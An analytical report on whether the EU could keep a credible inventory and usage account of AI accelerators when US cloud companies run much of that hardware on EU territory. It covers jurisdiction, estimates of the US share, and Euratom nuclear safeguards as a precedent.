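# US-Owned Cloud Providers and the Limits of an EU Account of AI Compute

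## What would an EU account of AI compute record, and what would make it credible?

In AI, "compute" means computing capacity or the work that computers do with it. Training a large AI model takes a great deal of compute, and running the model for millions of users takes more. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A large training run needs 10^25 FLOP or more. Nearly all of these operations happen on accelerators, which are chips that do many calculations in parallel. The best known are data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia.

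American companies own or run much of this hardware in the European Union. They are subject to EU law because the hardware is there, and to US law because they are American. A European body that tried to keep a credible record of the hardware and its use would have a partial precedent in Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which accounts for civil nuclear material in the member states whoever owns the plant. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to nuclear material. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes them as the main physical form of AI development, and as highly specialised, produced by a concentrated supply chain, and something governments can restrict access to.

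### The parties to a data centre

A data centre can involve four parties: the owner of the building, the owner of the chips, the operator that runs the site or the cloud service in it, and the customer whose work runs on the chips. One company often fills several of these roles, especially if it is a hyperscaler, the term the glossary of the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) uses for very large cloud providers, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In colocation, by contrast, the operator sells space, power, cooling and security to customers who install and manage their own machines.

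At the Sines Data Campus in Portugal, different companies fill the roles. Start Campus builds and operates the site. The British company Nscale supplies the accelerators. Nscale (2026) reports over 12,600 in the first building and plans to add more than 66,000 of a newer type from late 2027. Microsoft is the customer, and Laxmidas (2026), in *Start Campus in Sines to add 66,000 AI chips for Microsoft*, reported that it will use the capacity to serve its own customers. The Next Web describes a partnership in which Nscale provides the hardware and Microsoft the customer relationship.

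Start Campus, Nscale and Microsoft all have some claim to be the operator at Sines. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services. Start Campus runs the site, Nscale calls itself an AI cloud platform, and Microsoft sells cloud services to the eventual users. Each company would normally have different information to record. Start Campus can read the electricity meters, Nscale knows which chips it bought and where it put them, and Microsoft knows who its customers are and how many hours they rent. An authority that sent one questionnaire to "the operator" would therefore get incomplete answers, whichever company filled it in.

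### Inventory and use

An inventory account records which accelerators exist, where they are and who holds them. A use account records what work the accelerators did, how much of it and for whom. The inventory changes when someone delivers, moves, resells or scraps a chip, while use changes by the minute. A use account has to draw on the provider's usage records, which are logs of customers, machine hours and jobs, separate from the content that customers store or process.

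Even an inventory requires a choice of unit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI sites, estimates in *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* (2026) that the campus has 32,000 H100-equivalents, the capacity of 32,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. That is about two and a half H100-equivalents for each chip Nscale has announced for the first building. Epoch AI projects 472,000 H100-equivalents at the campus in the third quarter of 2027, nearly fifteen times the present figure, while Nscale's planned deliveries would raise the number of chips only about sixfold. The two sources may not assume the same delivery dates, but a register that counted chips and ignored their type would understate the growth.

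A good inventory also shows the maximum amount of computation a site could perform. An H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the arithmetic common in training, so the hardware now at Sines could do at most about 10^27 FLOP in a year. Nobody could hide a larger training run there in that time. But the inventory doesn't show what the chips were used for within that limit. They might have trained one very large model or answered billions of chatbot queries.

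How much a provider can report about the use of its compute depends on what it sells. The European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) sorts cloud services into infrastructure, platforms and applications. A customer who rents infrastructure gets a virtual computer and installs the software, so the provider can log the machine hours without knowing whether they were used for a language model or a weather forecast. A provider that sells a finished application runs the software itself and can know much more. An account of compute use will therefore be more detailed for some services than for others, unless some customers declare their work directly.

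Governments have several reasons to want such records. A ministry planning grid connections or industrial subsidies needs only an inventory of how much capacity exists and where. A regulator who doubts a developer's statement about the size of a training run needs evidence of how chips were used. Parties to a treaty limiting AI development would want both. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, governments can be confident that no covert, dangerous development is under way if they have accounted for nearly all AI chips and can verify that those chips are being used for something else. A chip usually has to be located before anyone can check its use. Strong controls inside the chips might one day remove the need to locate them, but an EU body that started now could not rely on that.

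### Three tests of credibility

A credible account is complete, meaning it includes every accelerator and job that the rules cover, and correct, meaning its entries match the facts. Someone other than the declarant (the company or government that supplied the figures) must also be able to check it.

Completeness is probably the hardest of these to establish, because an inspector can check an entry against the machine in the rack but has no entry to check for an undeclared chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could search for undeclared clusters and compare a building with its declared design, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites, to rule out hidden rooms full of chips. It also proposes chain-of-custody checks, which follow chips from one holder to the next and could work even if a developer spread its activity over fairly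 small clusters. But if training across thousands of consumer devices ever became highly effective, it would undermine any method that looks only at AI chips.

An inventory of chips is easier to check than a record of their use. An inspector can read a chip's serial number but cannot observe the work it did last month. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that measurements of power draw may distinguish the development of AI models from their deployment, but even if this works reliably, the measurements do not identify the customer.

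Epoch AI's figures for Sines give an idea of what outsiders can check on their own. The group combines satellite imagery, a model that estimates power from the cooling equipment, and company disclosures. Only the disclosures depend on the companies' word, so the method could expose a gross misstatement of the site's size, but not a few hundred missing chips or whose jobs ran on the others.

The dataset that Richardson and colleagues built from public sources shows how far such sources fall short of an account of AI compute. They could not identify the operators of 53% of the projects, which made up 36% of the investment value. Figures for chips or FLOP were mostly not public, so they used investment as a proxy for compute. They also warn that some countries deliberately underreport their computing projects. They rightly present the dataset as a sample and their estimates as rough, and a government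 could not base a treaty on data with those limits.

How much proof an account needs depends on who has to believe it. EU institutions might accept company declarations if they could punish false ones and make spot checks. The United States would want to know that the EU was not undercounting and that the record did not expose US companies' secrets. Other parties to an AI agreement, such as China, would have less reason to trust the EU, the United States or the companies, and would probably want evidence that none of the three could have altered. These demands conflict, because the more an account is opened to distrustful outsiders, the more the companies and the US government will want to keep out of it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) concludes that states would have strong incentives to misuse any access they gained through oversight of compute providers, given the commercial value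 of frontier models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the rivalry between the United States and China.

### Two kinds of jurisdiction

International law recognises both territorial jurisdiction, a state's authority over what is on its territory or happens there, and nationality jurisdiction, its authority over its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Neither cancels the other. A data centre in Portugal falls under Portuguese and EU law because of where it stands. If an American company provides the cloud service inside it, the United States can also give that company orders about it.

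Portugal and the EU can claim jurisdiction over the data centre at Sines because it is on their territory, Britain can do so through Nscale, and the United States through Microsoft. Richardson and colleagues add that the home country of the users whose data a centre stores may also assert a claim. They treat operators as "jurisdictional hooks", through which a government can reach machines abroad, and note that operators could keep records for whichever government has jurisdiction over them.

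A legal claim does not guarantee control. Whether a government can obtain records or restrict the use of machines depends, according to Richardson and colleagues, on enforcement power, company cooperation and existing international agreements. Portuguese police can enter a data centre in Sines, but if the usage records or the people who can retrieve them are in an office near Seattle, which the police cannot enter, they may gain access to little more than the machines. The US government can press the head office, but it cannot send inspectors into the data centre without Portugal's consent. *Governing Through the Cloud* predicts that oversight of AI compute will amplify the existing conflicts over data and privacy that surround global cloud companies.

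### Three ways to count one training run

Overlapping jurisdiction makes it unclear how to record a training run. Suppose a French company hires a US cloud provider to train a model with 1.2×10^26 FLOP, and the provider does one third of the work in Dublin and two thirds in Virginia. The EU and the United States could each count the run by the location of the machines, the nationality of the provider or the nationality of the customer.

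| Counting basis | EU total (FLOP) | US total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the machines | 4×10^25 | 8×10^25 |
| Nationality of the provider | 0 | 1.2×10^26 |
| Nationality of the customer | 1.2×10^26 | 0 |

Each row adds up to the true total, so the two governments' accounts agree as long as both use the same basis. If the EU counts by location and the United States by provider, the third of the run done in Dublin is counted twice and the sum comes to 1.6×10^26. If the EU counts by customer and the United States by provider, the whole run is counted twice. If the EU counts by provider and the United States by customer, the run is not counted at all, even though neither government has miscalculated or lied.

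The basis also decides which rules apply. If an EU rule covered training runs above 10^26 FLOP, this run would exceed the threshold when counted by the customer's nationality. An account based on location would include only the 4×10^25 FLOP performed in the EU, so the run would appear to be well below the threshold. Machine records from Dublin would not correct this, because the records for the other two thirds of the work are in Virginia.

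Location is the natural basis for an inventory, since a chip is in one place at a time and an inspector can go there. It also matches the EU's territorial authority. But it is a weak basis on its own for measuring use, as the Dublin figure shows. Counting by provider follows the company that holds the logs, but an EU account on that basis would omit everything that US companies run in Europe, defeating its purpose. It also needs a rule for subsidiaries. If the French company signed its contract with the provider's Irish subsidiary, the provider could be counted as Irish or American, and the zero in the table is based on counting it as American. Counting by customer comes closest to showing who ends up with the model, but it is only as good as the provider's knowledge of its customers, and a shell company in a third country could make the count wrong. The sensible course is to record location,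 provider and customer for every large job and to state the basis of any published total.

No EU body now keeps an account of either kind. The closest prospect is the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a regulation proposed on 3 June 2026 and still a proposal when the European Parliamentary Research Service updated its briefing on 18 November. In the accompanying memorandum, the Commission concedes that the EU's existing digital policy programme has no target for measuring progress in deploying compute capacity. Article 15 would oblige the Commission to "identify and monitor" the compute capacity available in the Union, the demand for data-centre capacity and the gap between them. The stated purpose is to monitor progress towards the digital policy programme's objectives, and the Commission would also identify underserved areas where member states could speed up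 data-centre construction. The article would not require individual accelerators or their holders to be registered, and it does not cover what work the machines do or for whom.

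## How much of the EU's compute do US companies run?

Published estimates of the US share use cloud revenue, data centre investment, electrical power, or the number of places where cloud companies offer accelerators. The estimates differ, partly because the company that owns a building is often not the one that sells the compute inside it. An inventory account would need a count of accelerators, which none of these measures provides.

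### Cloud revenue

The European Commission states in its proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) that three non-EU hyperscalers control over 70% of the European cloud market. EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stagnated since. In its impact assessment, the Commission names the hyperscalers as Amazon, Microsoft and Google and puts their share at "around 70%", which is probably the safer wording. The numbers match those in *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025), a release on cloud revenue by the market research firm Synergy Research Group. European providers more than tripled their sales between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion, so their share roughly halved.

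Oracle, Salesforce and IBM, which are also American, ranked fourth to sixth in Europe behind the three hyperscalers in the second quarter of 2024, according to a Synergy ranking that the European Commission reproduces. The largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% of revenue each. If Oracle, Salesforce and IBM each have at least as much, the US share is about 76% or more. It can't be much above 85%, because European providers have 15%.

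Revenue is a poor guide to who runs AI hardware, though. The figures cover all cloud computing, so they include what companies such as Netflix pay to run their core systems on Amazon's cloud. "Europe" in industry data usually includes the United Kingdom, and a European customer may be paying for machines in Virginia. Some compute also earns no cloud revenue. Saari and Wu (2026), in *Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe*, note that Meta and Apple build capacity exclusively for their own use, and Google earns no cloud revenue when it trains its own models on its own chips.

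Prices also differ between providers, so a company with most of the revenue need not have most of the compute. Saari and Wu cite an estimate from the Uptime Institute, a data-centre research body, that a server with Nvidia H100 chips cost $98 an hour from a hyperscaler and $34 from a neocloud, a newer kind of company that specialises in renting out AI chips. If hyperscalers took 70% of all spending on such servers and every other seller charged the neocloud price, the hyperscalers would have supplied only about 45% of the machine hours. This is an extreme case, since large customers negotiate discounts and not every rival is a neocloud.

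### Investment

Richardson and colleagues reviewed data centres outside the United States using investment as a proxy for compute, which avoids the problem of rental prices. They searched public sources on 193 countries and found 775 projects in 123 of them. By the time they stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, the projects represented $360 billion of existing and planned investment. The table gives each operator group's share, with separate columns for projects that had reported AI applications.

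| Operator | Projects | Investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

US companies run relatively few of these projects, but theirs are the expensive ones. Where the operator is known, they account for about 75% of the value. Some projects have no identified operator, so the US share of AI investment in the sample could be anywhere from 56%, if US companies run none of those projects, to 81%, if they run all of them. For all investment, the range is 48% to 84%.

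Richardson and colleagues suggest they may have understated the American role, because companies planning a data centre don't always announce who will operate it. They could instead have overstated it if journalists are more likely to name Microsoft than a small local firm.

These figures are worldwide, and the paper gives no separate figure for the EU. The dataset lists each project's country and, where known, its operator, so a researcher could calculate an EU share, though with the same gaps. That share might be lower than the worldwide one because Europe has its own established cloud companies, such as OVH and Orange, which are among the most common names in the dataset. But US operators were also common throughout Europe.

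The sample includes announced projects, and Richardson and colleagues found reports of setbacks, such as delays, cancellations or difficulty finding customers, for 12% of all projects. The rate was 27% in Ireland and 25% in both France and the Netherlands, three of the EU's four largest data-centre markets. The data are also old for such a fast-growing industry. According to Saari and Wu, capital spending on AI infrastructure reached a record $400 billion in 2025 alone. That figure includes the United States, but it is more than the total for the whole dataset.

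The definition of an operator also affects the result. Richardson and colleagues treated a list of well-known companies as operators by default, then checked each case by hand. The list includes Equinix, a US company that mainly sells colocation. A European bank could own every chip in an Equinix building and be the only party that knew what the chips were used for, and the project would still count toward the US share.

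The American share rises to 68% of all investment and 93% of AI investment when companies are counted in any role, including owner, sponsor or hardware supplier. Every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues could find chip information used American-designed GPUs. The 93% figure therefore measures dependence on American industry and is much too high as an estimate of what American companies run.

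Richardson and colleagues estimate that the US government could have a jurisdictional claim on about 76% of the world's compute. They add the 54% of capacity that they place inside the United States to 48% of the remaining 46%. The 54% comes from a Synergy release about hyperscale data centres. With the European Commission's figure of 42% for the US share of all installed data-centre capacity, the same calculation gives about 70%. Both results depend mostly on hardware in the United States, so neither helps estimate how much of the EU's compute US companies run.

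### Electrical power

The data-centre industry measures capacity in megawatts, because the power supply limits how many machines a site can run. In its impact assessment, the European Commission expected installed capacity in the EU to reach 12.4 gigawatts (GW) in 2025, with 65% of the market in Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland. The estimate comes from research by the consultancy Technopolis and partner firms, which the Commission released as the *Study on Cloud and AI Development in the EU* (2026).

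The consultants counted commercial sites listed in a public directory, others found in a survey, and publicly known hyperscaler sites. They left out companies' private data centres, which include most dedicated high-performance computing facilities, so the total omits some of the machines best suited to training AI models. DCNN's *EUDCA publishes its new 2026 report* gives a higher figure from the European Data Centre Association, 14.8 GW, but that figure covers Europe, not just the EU.

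Both totals combine AI hardware with ordinary servers. Saari and Wu put the power draw of a rack at 12 to 15 kilowatts in a traditional data centre and 100 to 150 kilowatts in an AI data centre. Two sites with the same grid connection could contain very different numbers of accelerators, so a company's share of the megawatts may differ greatly from its share of AI compute.

Power figures better show how much capacity US companies use in other companies' buildings. Mobile Europe's *European cloud providers tread water in growing market* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have more than 140 hyperscale data centres of their own in Europe. Large US technology companies are also the biggest customers of colocation firms, according to *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power*, an analysis by the Dutch research organisation SOMO. Saari and Wu cite a 2023 source's estimate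 that hyperscalers contract 70% to 75% of the capacity that firms such as Digital Realty and Equinix build. The European Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for 65% of European demand for data centres by 2028.

Leasing on this scale greatly changes the count. If a country had 100 megawatts of capacity, with 40 owned by American hyperscalers and 60 by local colocation firms, a register of building owners would put the American share at 40%. If the hyperscalers also leased 70% of the colocation space, they would run the machines in another 42 megawatts, and their share would be 82%. Colocation firms keep their customers' names confidential, so an outsider who knew only who owned the buildings could not correct the figure.

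### Cloud regions with accelerators

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) look more directly at AI hardware. They distinguish three meanings of "compute sovereignty": how much AI compute is in a country, the nationality of the data centres' owners, and the nationality of the accelerators' suppliers. Their census covers nine public cloud providers that together hold about 70% of the global market: three American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud).

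The census covers cloud regions, which are clusters of large, interconnected data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the researchers found 225 regions, and that 132 of them, spread across 33 countries, had accelerators. Of those 132, the EU had 27, the United States 26 and China 22. The number of regions is a poor measure of capacity, since by the Commission's figures the EU has 20% of the world's installed data-centre capacity and the United States has 42%.

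Researchers for the census look at providers' websites and customer interfaces and record which types of accelerator each region offers. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes this method, which an earlier pilot also used. The researchers can't see how many accelerators there are, so a region with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. The census also covers only public cloud services, so it misses private clusters and government supercomputers.

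In the census, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have both data centres on their territory and a domestic company running them. Counting small local providers outside the nine might add a few more. Elsewhere in the EU, the public AI cloud in the census belongs to foreign companies, though these may be from another member state. Nvidia supplies most of the accelerators, whoever runs the data centre.

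Saari and Wu wrote in May 2026 that systematic data on the AI cloud market's size, geography and companies were unavailable, and that researchers had to work case by case. Individual cases are often hard to classify.

### Sites with several nationalities

At the Sines campus in Portugal, for example, the British company Nscale owns the accelerators and Microsoft rents them. Counting compute by who owns the accelerators would add nothing from Sines to the US share, while counting it by who sells it to final users would add all the capacity Microsoft rents there. The choice will matter more as the campus grows.

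These arrangements have an economic cause and will probably become more common. Saari and Wu studied 19 European AI cloud providers and found that most neoclouds borrow against their chips to pay for them. The chips lose their value in two to six years, so the companies need to keep them in use almost all the time to repay the debt. Hospitals, defence ministries and other customers that want a European supplier don't provide enough work, so many of the largest neoclouds rent their machines to the hyperscalers as overflow capacity. Adding European-owned accelerators may do little to reduce the share of the EU's compute that American companies control.

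European public funding can also make a hyperscaler's site look European in a register that records only the source of the funds. Saari and Wu discuss one such site, at Lacchiarella in Italy, which the European Investment Bank helped to finance.

Some European companies sell cloud services that run on US providers' hardware. The Commission's impact assessment describes European telecoms companies that entered cloud computing mostly as partners of US providers and became "de facto resellers". A survey of sales could therefore credit European companies with revenue from compute that US providers run.

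Ownership can also change while the machines stay where they are. The Commission cites the US company Kyndryl's planned takeover of Solvinity, a Dutch cloud provider that supports the Dutch government's digital identity service. After such a sale, a register would need to reclassify every machine the acquired company ran.

The American share may also differ between training models and running them. Saari and Wu describe a pattern in which companies train large models on European public supercomputers, then move them to American hyperscalers to serve customers. They call EU policy's neglect of this second stage "handover blindness". Tech Policy Press' *How AI keeps Europe hooked on US cloud* gives a further example of reliance on American providers: DeepL, a European AI company that markets itself on sovereignty, has partnered with Amazon's cloud business. Counting only publicly funded training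 would make the American role look much smaller than if the daily running of models were included.

Some of the sites counted in figures for "Europe" are outside the EU. Saari and Wu name Norway and Iceland as core locations for the expansion of AI compute. Both have close economic ties to the EU, but neither is a member state, so an EU account based on location would exclude their data centres even if all their customers were in Germany.

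### How firm an answer is possible

The best-supported figure is that Amazon, Microsoft and Google take about 70% of European cloud revenue. This figure can't be used as the US share of the EU's accelerators, because revenue data don't show how many accelerators any company has.

US companies probably run more than half of the EU's commercial AI compute, including capacity in space they lease. They are the operators for at least 56% of the AI investment in Richardson and colleagues' worldwide sample, and hyperscalers contract most of Europe's colocation capacity. Both pieces of evidence have serious faults, but the estimate would be wrong only if both overstated the American role in the EU. The share could well be below half if we count only the buildings that US companies own.

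The estimate leaves out public supercomputers and companies' private clusters, whose size relative to the commercial cloud is uncertain. It also doesn't measure how heavily the accelerators are used. A US company with half the accelerators might do much more than half the work if it kept them busier than its rivals did, and the public figures don't include usage rates.

An EU account that omitted US-run machines would therefore probably miss most of the commercial AI compute on EU territory. This problem is unlikely to go away soon. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*, the Commission wants European providers to have 30% of the market by 2035, which would still leave 70% to foreign companies.

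Without a reliable total, it is also harder to test whether an account is complete. If Amazon declared 200,000 accelerators in the EU, officials would have no independent figure to check it against. The EU would have to build its first total largely from the declarations of the companies it wanted to check.

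## Why can Euratom account for nuclear material whoever owns the plant?

Euratom's account of nuclear material also starts from what companies declare, but European Commission inspectors can visit a plant and measure the uranium to check the declaration. These checks, called "safeguards", are meant to establish that civil nuclear material has stayed in the uses its holders declared. The duties fall on whoever runs the plant and apply because the plant is in a member state, so the nationality of its shareholders makes almost no difference.

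### Who has to report

The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), usually called the Euratom Treaty, requires the European Commission to satisfy itself that nobody in the member states diverts ores, source materials or special fissile materials from their declared uses (Article 77). Source materials are mainly natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium. Special fissile materials are mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, which contains more of the easily split isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium does. Article 78 places the first reporting duty on "anyone" who sets up or operates an installation that uses source or special fissile materials.

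The Treaty's definition of a company is just as broad. Article 196 defines an "undertaking" as one that pursues "all or any of its activities" in the member states' territories within the relevant field (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016). The definition applies wherever the company has its registered office and whoever holds its shares.

*Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (European Commission, 2025) sets out the detailed duties. It replaced a 2005 regulation and has been in force since 6 July 2025, although some of its new reporting forms don't apply until October 2028. A 2022 evaluation found that the old rules had been successful but had gradually become less effective, mostly because the industry and its technology had changed (European Commission, 2025).

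The regulation binds "any person or undertaking" that sets up or operates an installation for producing, processing, storing or otherwise using nuclear material. Because this includes storage, a company that only keeps uranium for others still has to report it. The regulation defines the operator as the person or undertaking legally responsible for setting up or operating the installation. Its reactor questionnaire has separate lines for the owner and the operator, but the operator has to keep the accounts.

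The operator of a nuclear plant is less likely to be in doubt than the operator of the Sines data centre, because the law gives all the reporting duties to the one company legally responsible for the installation.

Some material is outside the system because of its military purpose. Article 84 of the Treaty excludes material being processed for defence or held in a military establishment under an operational plan. The regulation has special rules for France, the only member state with nuclear weapons. There is no similar exclusion for foreign companies.

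### From plant design to inspection

The operator of a new plant must send the Commission a full description of it at least 200 days before the first delivery of uranium. For a large plant, the operator must also send a preliminary version as soon as it has settled the main design options. The description covers the layout, the routes the material will take and the points where the operator will measure it. Inspectors can later compare the plant with this description.

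The Commission then divides the plant into material balance areas. Each area is all or part of the plant, drawn so that the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves it and, when necessary, everything inside. The Commission sets the boundaries of each area, the measurement points and the frequency of stocktaking in a decision addressed to the operator. The decision also covers seals, cameras and other surveillance, on terms agreed with the operator.

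For each area, the operator keeps two sets of records. Operating records are the raw evidence, such as shipping documents, instrument calibrations and a list of items with their locations. Accounting records show every change in the stock, so the operator can work out at any time how much should be there. The operator must keep both sets for at least five years after the material has gone.

The operator sends the Commission an inventory change report every month, normally within 15 days of the month's end. A report is due even when nothing has changed, so the Commission can notice at once if a plant stops reporting. The operator also measures or counts all the nuclear material in the area once per calendar year, with no more than 14 months between counts. It then has 30 days to send a list of every batch and a material balance report.

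Other companies that handle the material or arrange its sale keep records too. Carriers may accept or hand over nuclear material only with a signed receipt. Brokers must keep details of each supply contract for five years after it expires. Operators must notify the Commission before they unpack large imports or pack large exports.

"Large" here means more than one effective kilogram, a unit that gives more weight to material that is more useful for weapons. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, effective kilograms are the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. One effective kilogram is one kilogram of plutonium, 625 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4%, or ten tonnes of natural uranium. H100-equivalents similarly give more weight to more powerful accelerators.

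### A worked balance

Suppose staff at a fuel factory measured 100,000 kg of enriched uranium at the last stocktaking. The factory has since received 40,000 kg and shipped 38,000 kg, and the staff now measure the stock again.

| Entry | Uranium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, as measured | 100,000 |
| Received | + 40,000 |
| Shipped | − 38,000 |
| Closing stock on the books | 102,000 |
| Closing stock, as measured | 101,970 |
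| Material unaccounted for | 30 |

The 30 kg may not be missing, because scales and samples are never exact. If each of the four measured quantities has a standard error of 0.02%, that is 20 kg for the opening stock, 8 kg for the receipts, 7.6 kg for the shipments and 20.4 kg for the closing stock. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the whole balance is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 31 kg. A gap of 30 kg is then what we would expect from measurement error alone. With instruments ten times as accurate, the standard error would be about 3 kg and the same gap would need another explanation.

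Small gaps become more informative over time. If the factory was 30 kg short every year for ten years, the total would be 300 kg. The standard error over the decade would be less than 50 kg, because each closing stock is also the next year's opening stock and its error cancels out. Somebody might be removing uranium, or one of the scales might always read slightly wrong. The regulation requires operators to record estimates of random and systematic errors, partly so that they can tell these cases apart. An operator who has reason to think an unusual incident has caused a loss must send a special report without waiting for the annual balance.

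How much a gap matters also depends on the material. Thirty kilograms of uranium enriched to 4% is only about 0.05 effective kilograms, while thirty kilograms of plutonium would be 30 effective kilograms.

The Commission can also compare what two plants report about a delivery between them. If one EU plant reports shipping 40,000 kg and the next reports receiving 39,900 kg, the Commission can ask about the missing 100 kg. To hide a diversion from this check, a company would need a matching false entry at the other plant, which may well have a different owner.

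A balance can't reveal material that never entered the books. If the factory received 500 kg and sent it on before the stocktaking without recording either transfer, the figures would still agree. To catch that, the Commission has to rely on suppliers' records, import notices, the declared design of the plant and its inspectors' own observations. Outside France, it also receives a yearly description of each nuclear site, including buildings without nuclear material, under an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Checking that the records are complete is therefore the harder test for uranium too.

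### The inspectors' powers

Under Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty, inspectors shall "at all times have access to all places and data". They may also speak to anyone whose job involves the material, as far as safeguards require. The member state can send officials to accompany the inspectors, but these officials may not delay them.

If someone refuses to let the inspectors in, the Commission asks the President of the Court of Justice of the European Union for an order, and the President must decide within three days. If that would take too long, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. The national authorities must then ensure that the inspectors can enter the places named in the order.

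Article 81 gives inspectors access to data as well as places, and doesn't limit this to data stored on site. But the enforcement clause mentions only places, and national authorities can't enforce access outside their own territory. This gap matters little for nuclear material, because the most important evidence is the material itself, which is inside the plant.

The Commission can also penalise a company that breaches the safeguards rules. It can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, put the company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material. None of these penalties is a fine. The two heaviest affect a plant and material inside the EU, so a foreign owner can't avoid them by keeping its money elsewhere. An appeal suspends the penalty unless the Court orders immediate enforcement.

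### Does it matter that the Community owns the material?

Under Article 86 of the Treaty, special fissile materials belong to the Community, including enriched uranium that a private company has imported and paid for. Article 87 gives anyone who has properly come into possession of the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to safeguards and other Treaty duties. Any gain or loss in its value goes to the holder, so the company has most of what an ordinary owner would want.

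Euratom's accounting for nuclear material hardly seems to depend on its ownership of that material. If it did, the precedent would be of little use for AI, since nobody proposes that the EU should take legal title to Microsoft's chips.

Natural uranium shows most clearly that Euratom's accounting doesn't depend on the Community owning the material. The Community doesn't own it, and national law decides who does. Operators still report it in the same monthly and annual accounts as enriched uranium, and the same inspectors check it. The Commission can also take natural uranium away as a penalty, so this power can't depend on Community ownership either.

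The legal texts also base Euratom's accounting on safeguards rather than ownership. Article 86 of the Treaty gives the Community ownership of special fissile materials that are "subject to the safeguards", so ownership follows from the safeguards, not the reverse. The four Treaty articles that the regulation lists as its basis are all about safeguards. The Treaty does set up an account connected with ownership, but it is a financial account that tracks the material's value and wouldn't tell an inspector where to find a particular batch.

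When six governments negotiated the Treaty between 1955 and 1957, they fought over whether Euratom should own fissile material and have a monopoly on supplying it. According to CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, France argued that a monopoly was the best way to guarantee everyone access to the material and control how they used it. The final Treaty gave a supply agency the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts. That right probably helps with accounting, because the contracts are further evidence of what should arrive at a plant. But an authority could get the same information without owning anything, by requiring sellers to report their sales.

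### A foreign-owned factory in Sweden

Westinghouse, a nuclear company headquartered in Pennsylvania, makes reactor fuel in Västerås, Sweden. Its owners are also from outside the EU. Cameco, a Canadian uranium producer, reports that it has held 49% since November 2023 and that the investment group Brookfield holds the other 51%. According to World Nuclear News' *Cameco announces IPO plan for Westinghouse* (2026), the two still owned the company in July 2026, when Westinghouse filed a confidential draft for a public sale of shares.

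Under Article 41 of the regulation, if a person or company established outside the Community controls an installation, the installation's local management must fulfil every duty in the regulation. Westinghouse has a Swedish company, Westinghouse Electric Sweden AB. Ukrinform's *Energoatom, Westinghouse sign agreements to manufacture nuclear fuel components* names its managing director as a signatory of a deal with Ukraine's nuclear utility. The managers in Västerås therefore can't refuse to answer an inspector's question on the grounds that only the head office in Pennsylvania may reply.

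A share sale would hardly affect the account. The operator would have to update the owner's name, but the uranium would stay in the same material balance area under the same local managers.

Article 41 is practical because staff at the factory in Västerås receive the uranium, weigh it and know where it is, so they have what they need to comply. Staff have to do this work at the factory, even if the head office would prefer otherwise.

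The regulation doesn't require operators to store their records on site. In its reactor questionnaire, operators state where inspectors can consult the records and in what language. Suppose Westinghouse kept the Västerås accounts on a server in Pennsylvania and the head office cut off access. The inspectors would lose the book figure until someone restored access. But they could still rebuild much of the account by sealing the stores, measuring the uranium, and comparing the result with earlier monthly reports and with the records of suppliers and customers.

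The Västerås factory shows that the rules cover a foreign-owned plant. But one factory can't show how well they would work if companies under one foreign government ran most of the industry, as US companies probably run most commercial AI compute in the EU.

### Uranium with American conditions attached

Nuclear material can also be subject to foreign law, whoever owns the plant. Kerr and Nikitin (2026) explain in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* that US law allows significant nuclear exports only to partners that have a cooperation agreement with the United States. Unless the president grants an exemption, an agreement with a state that has no nuclear weapons must guarantee permanent safeguards on what the United States supplies and rule out military use. The partner also needs American consent before transferring, enriching or reprocessing the material (reprocessing separates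 plutonium and uranium from used fuel). In some cases the United States can demand the material back.

Euratom has had such agreements with the United States since 1958. The current one is the *Agreement for cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (1996). Its initial thirty-year term ended on 12 April 2026, but it continues for five years at a time unless one side gives six months' notice. Kerr and Nikitin still listed it in September 2026, so it is presumably in its first extension.

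The agreement fits American conditions into a system based on location. Nuclear material from the United States comes under the agreement when it enters the Community's territorial jurisdiction, if the two sides have exchanged written notices about the shipment. The safeguards required in Europe are those of Euratom and the IAEA, so the United States relies on European and international inspectors. The United States also gave some of its consent in advance, so European plants may enrich American uranium up to 20% without asking each time and may reprocess it at facilities on an agreed list.

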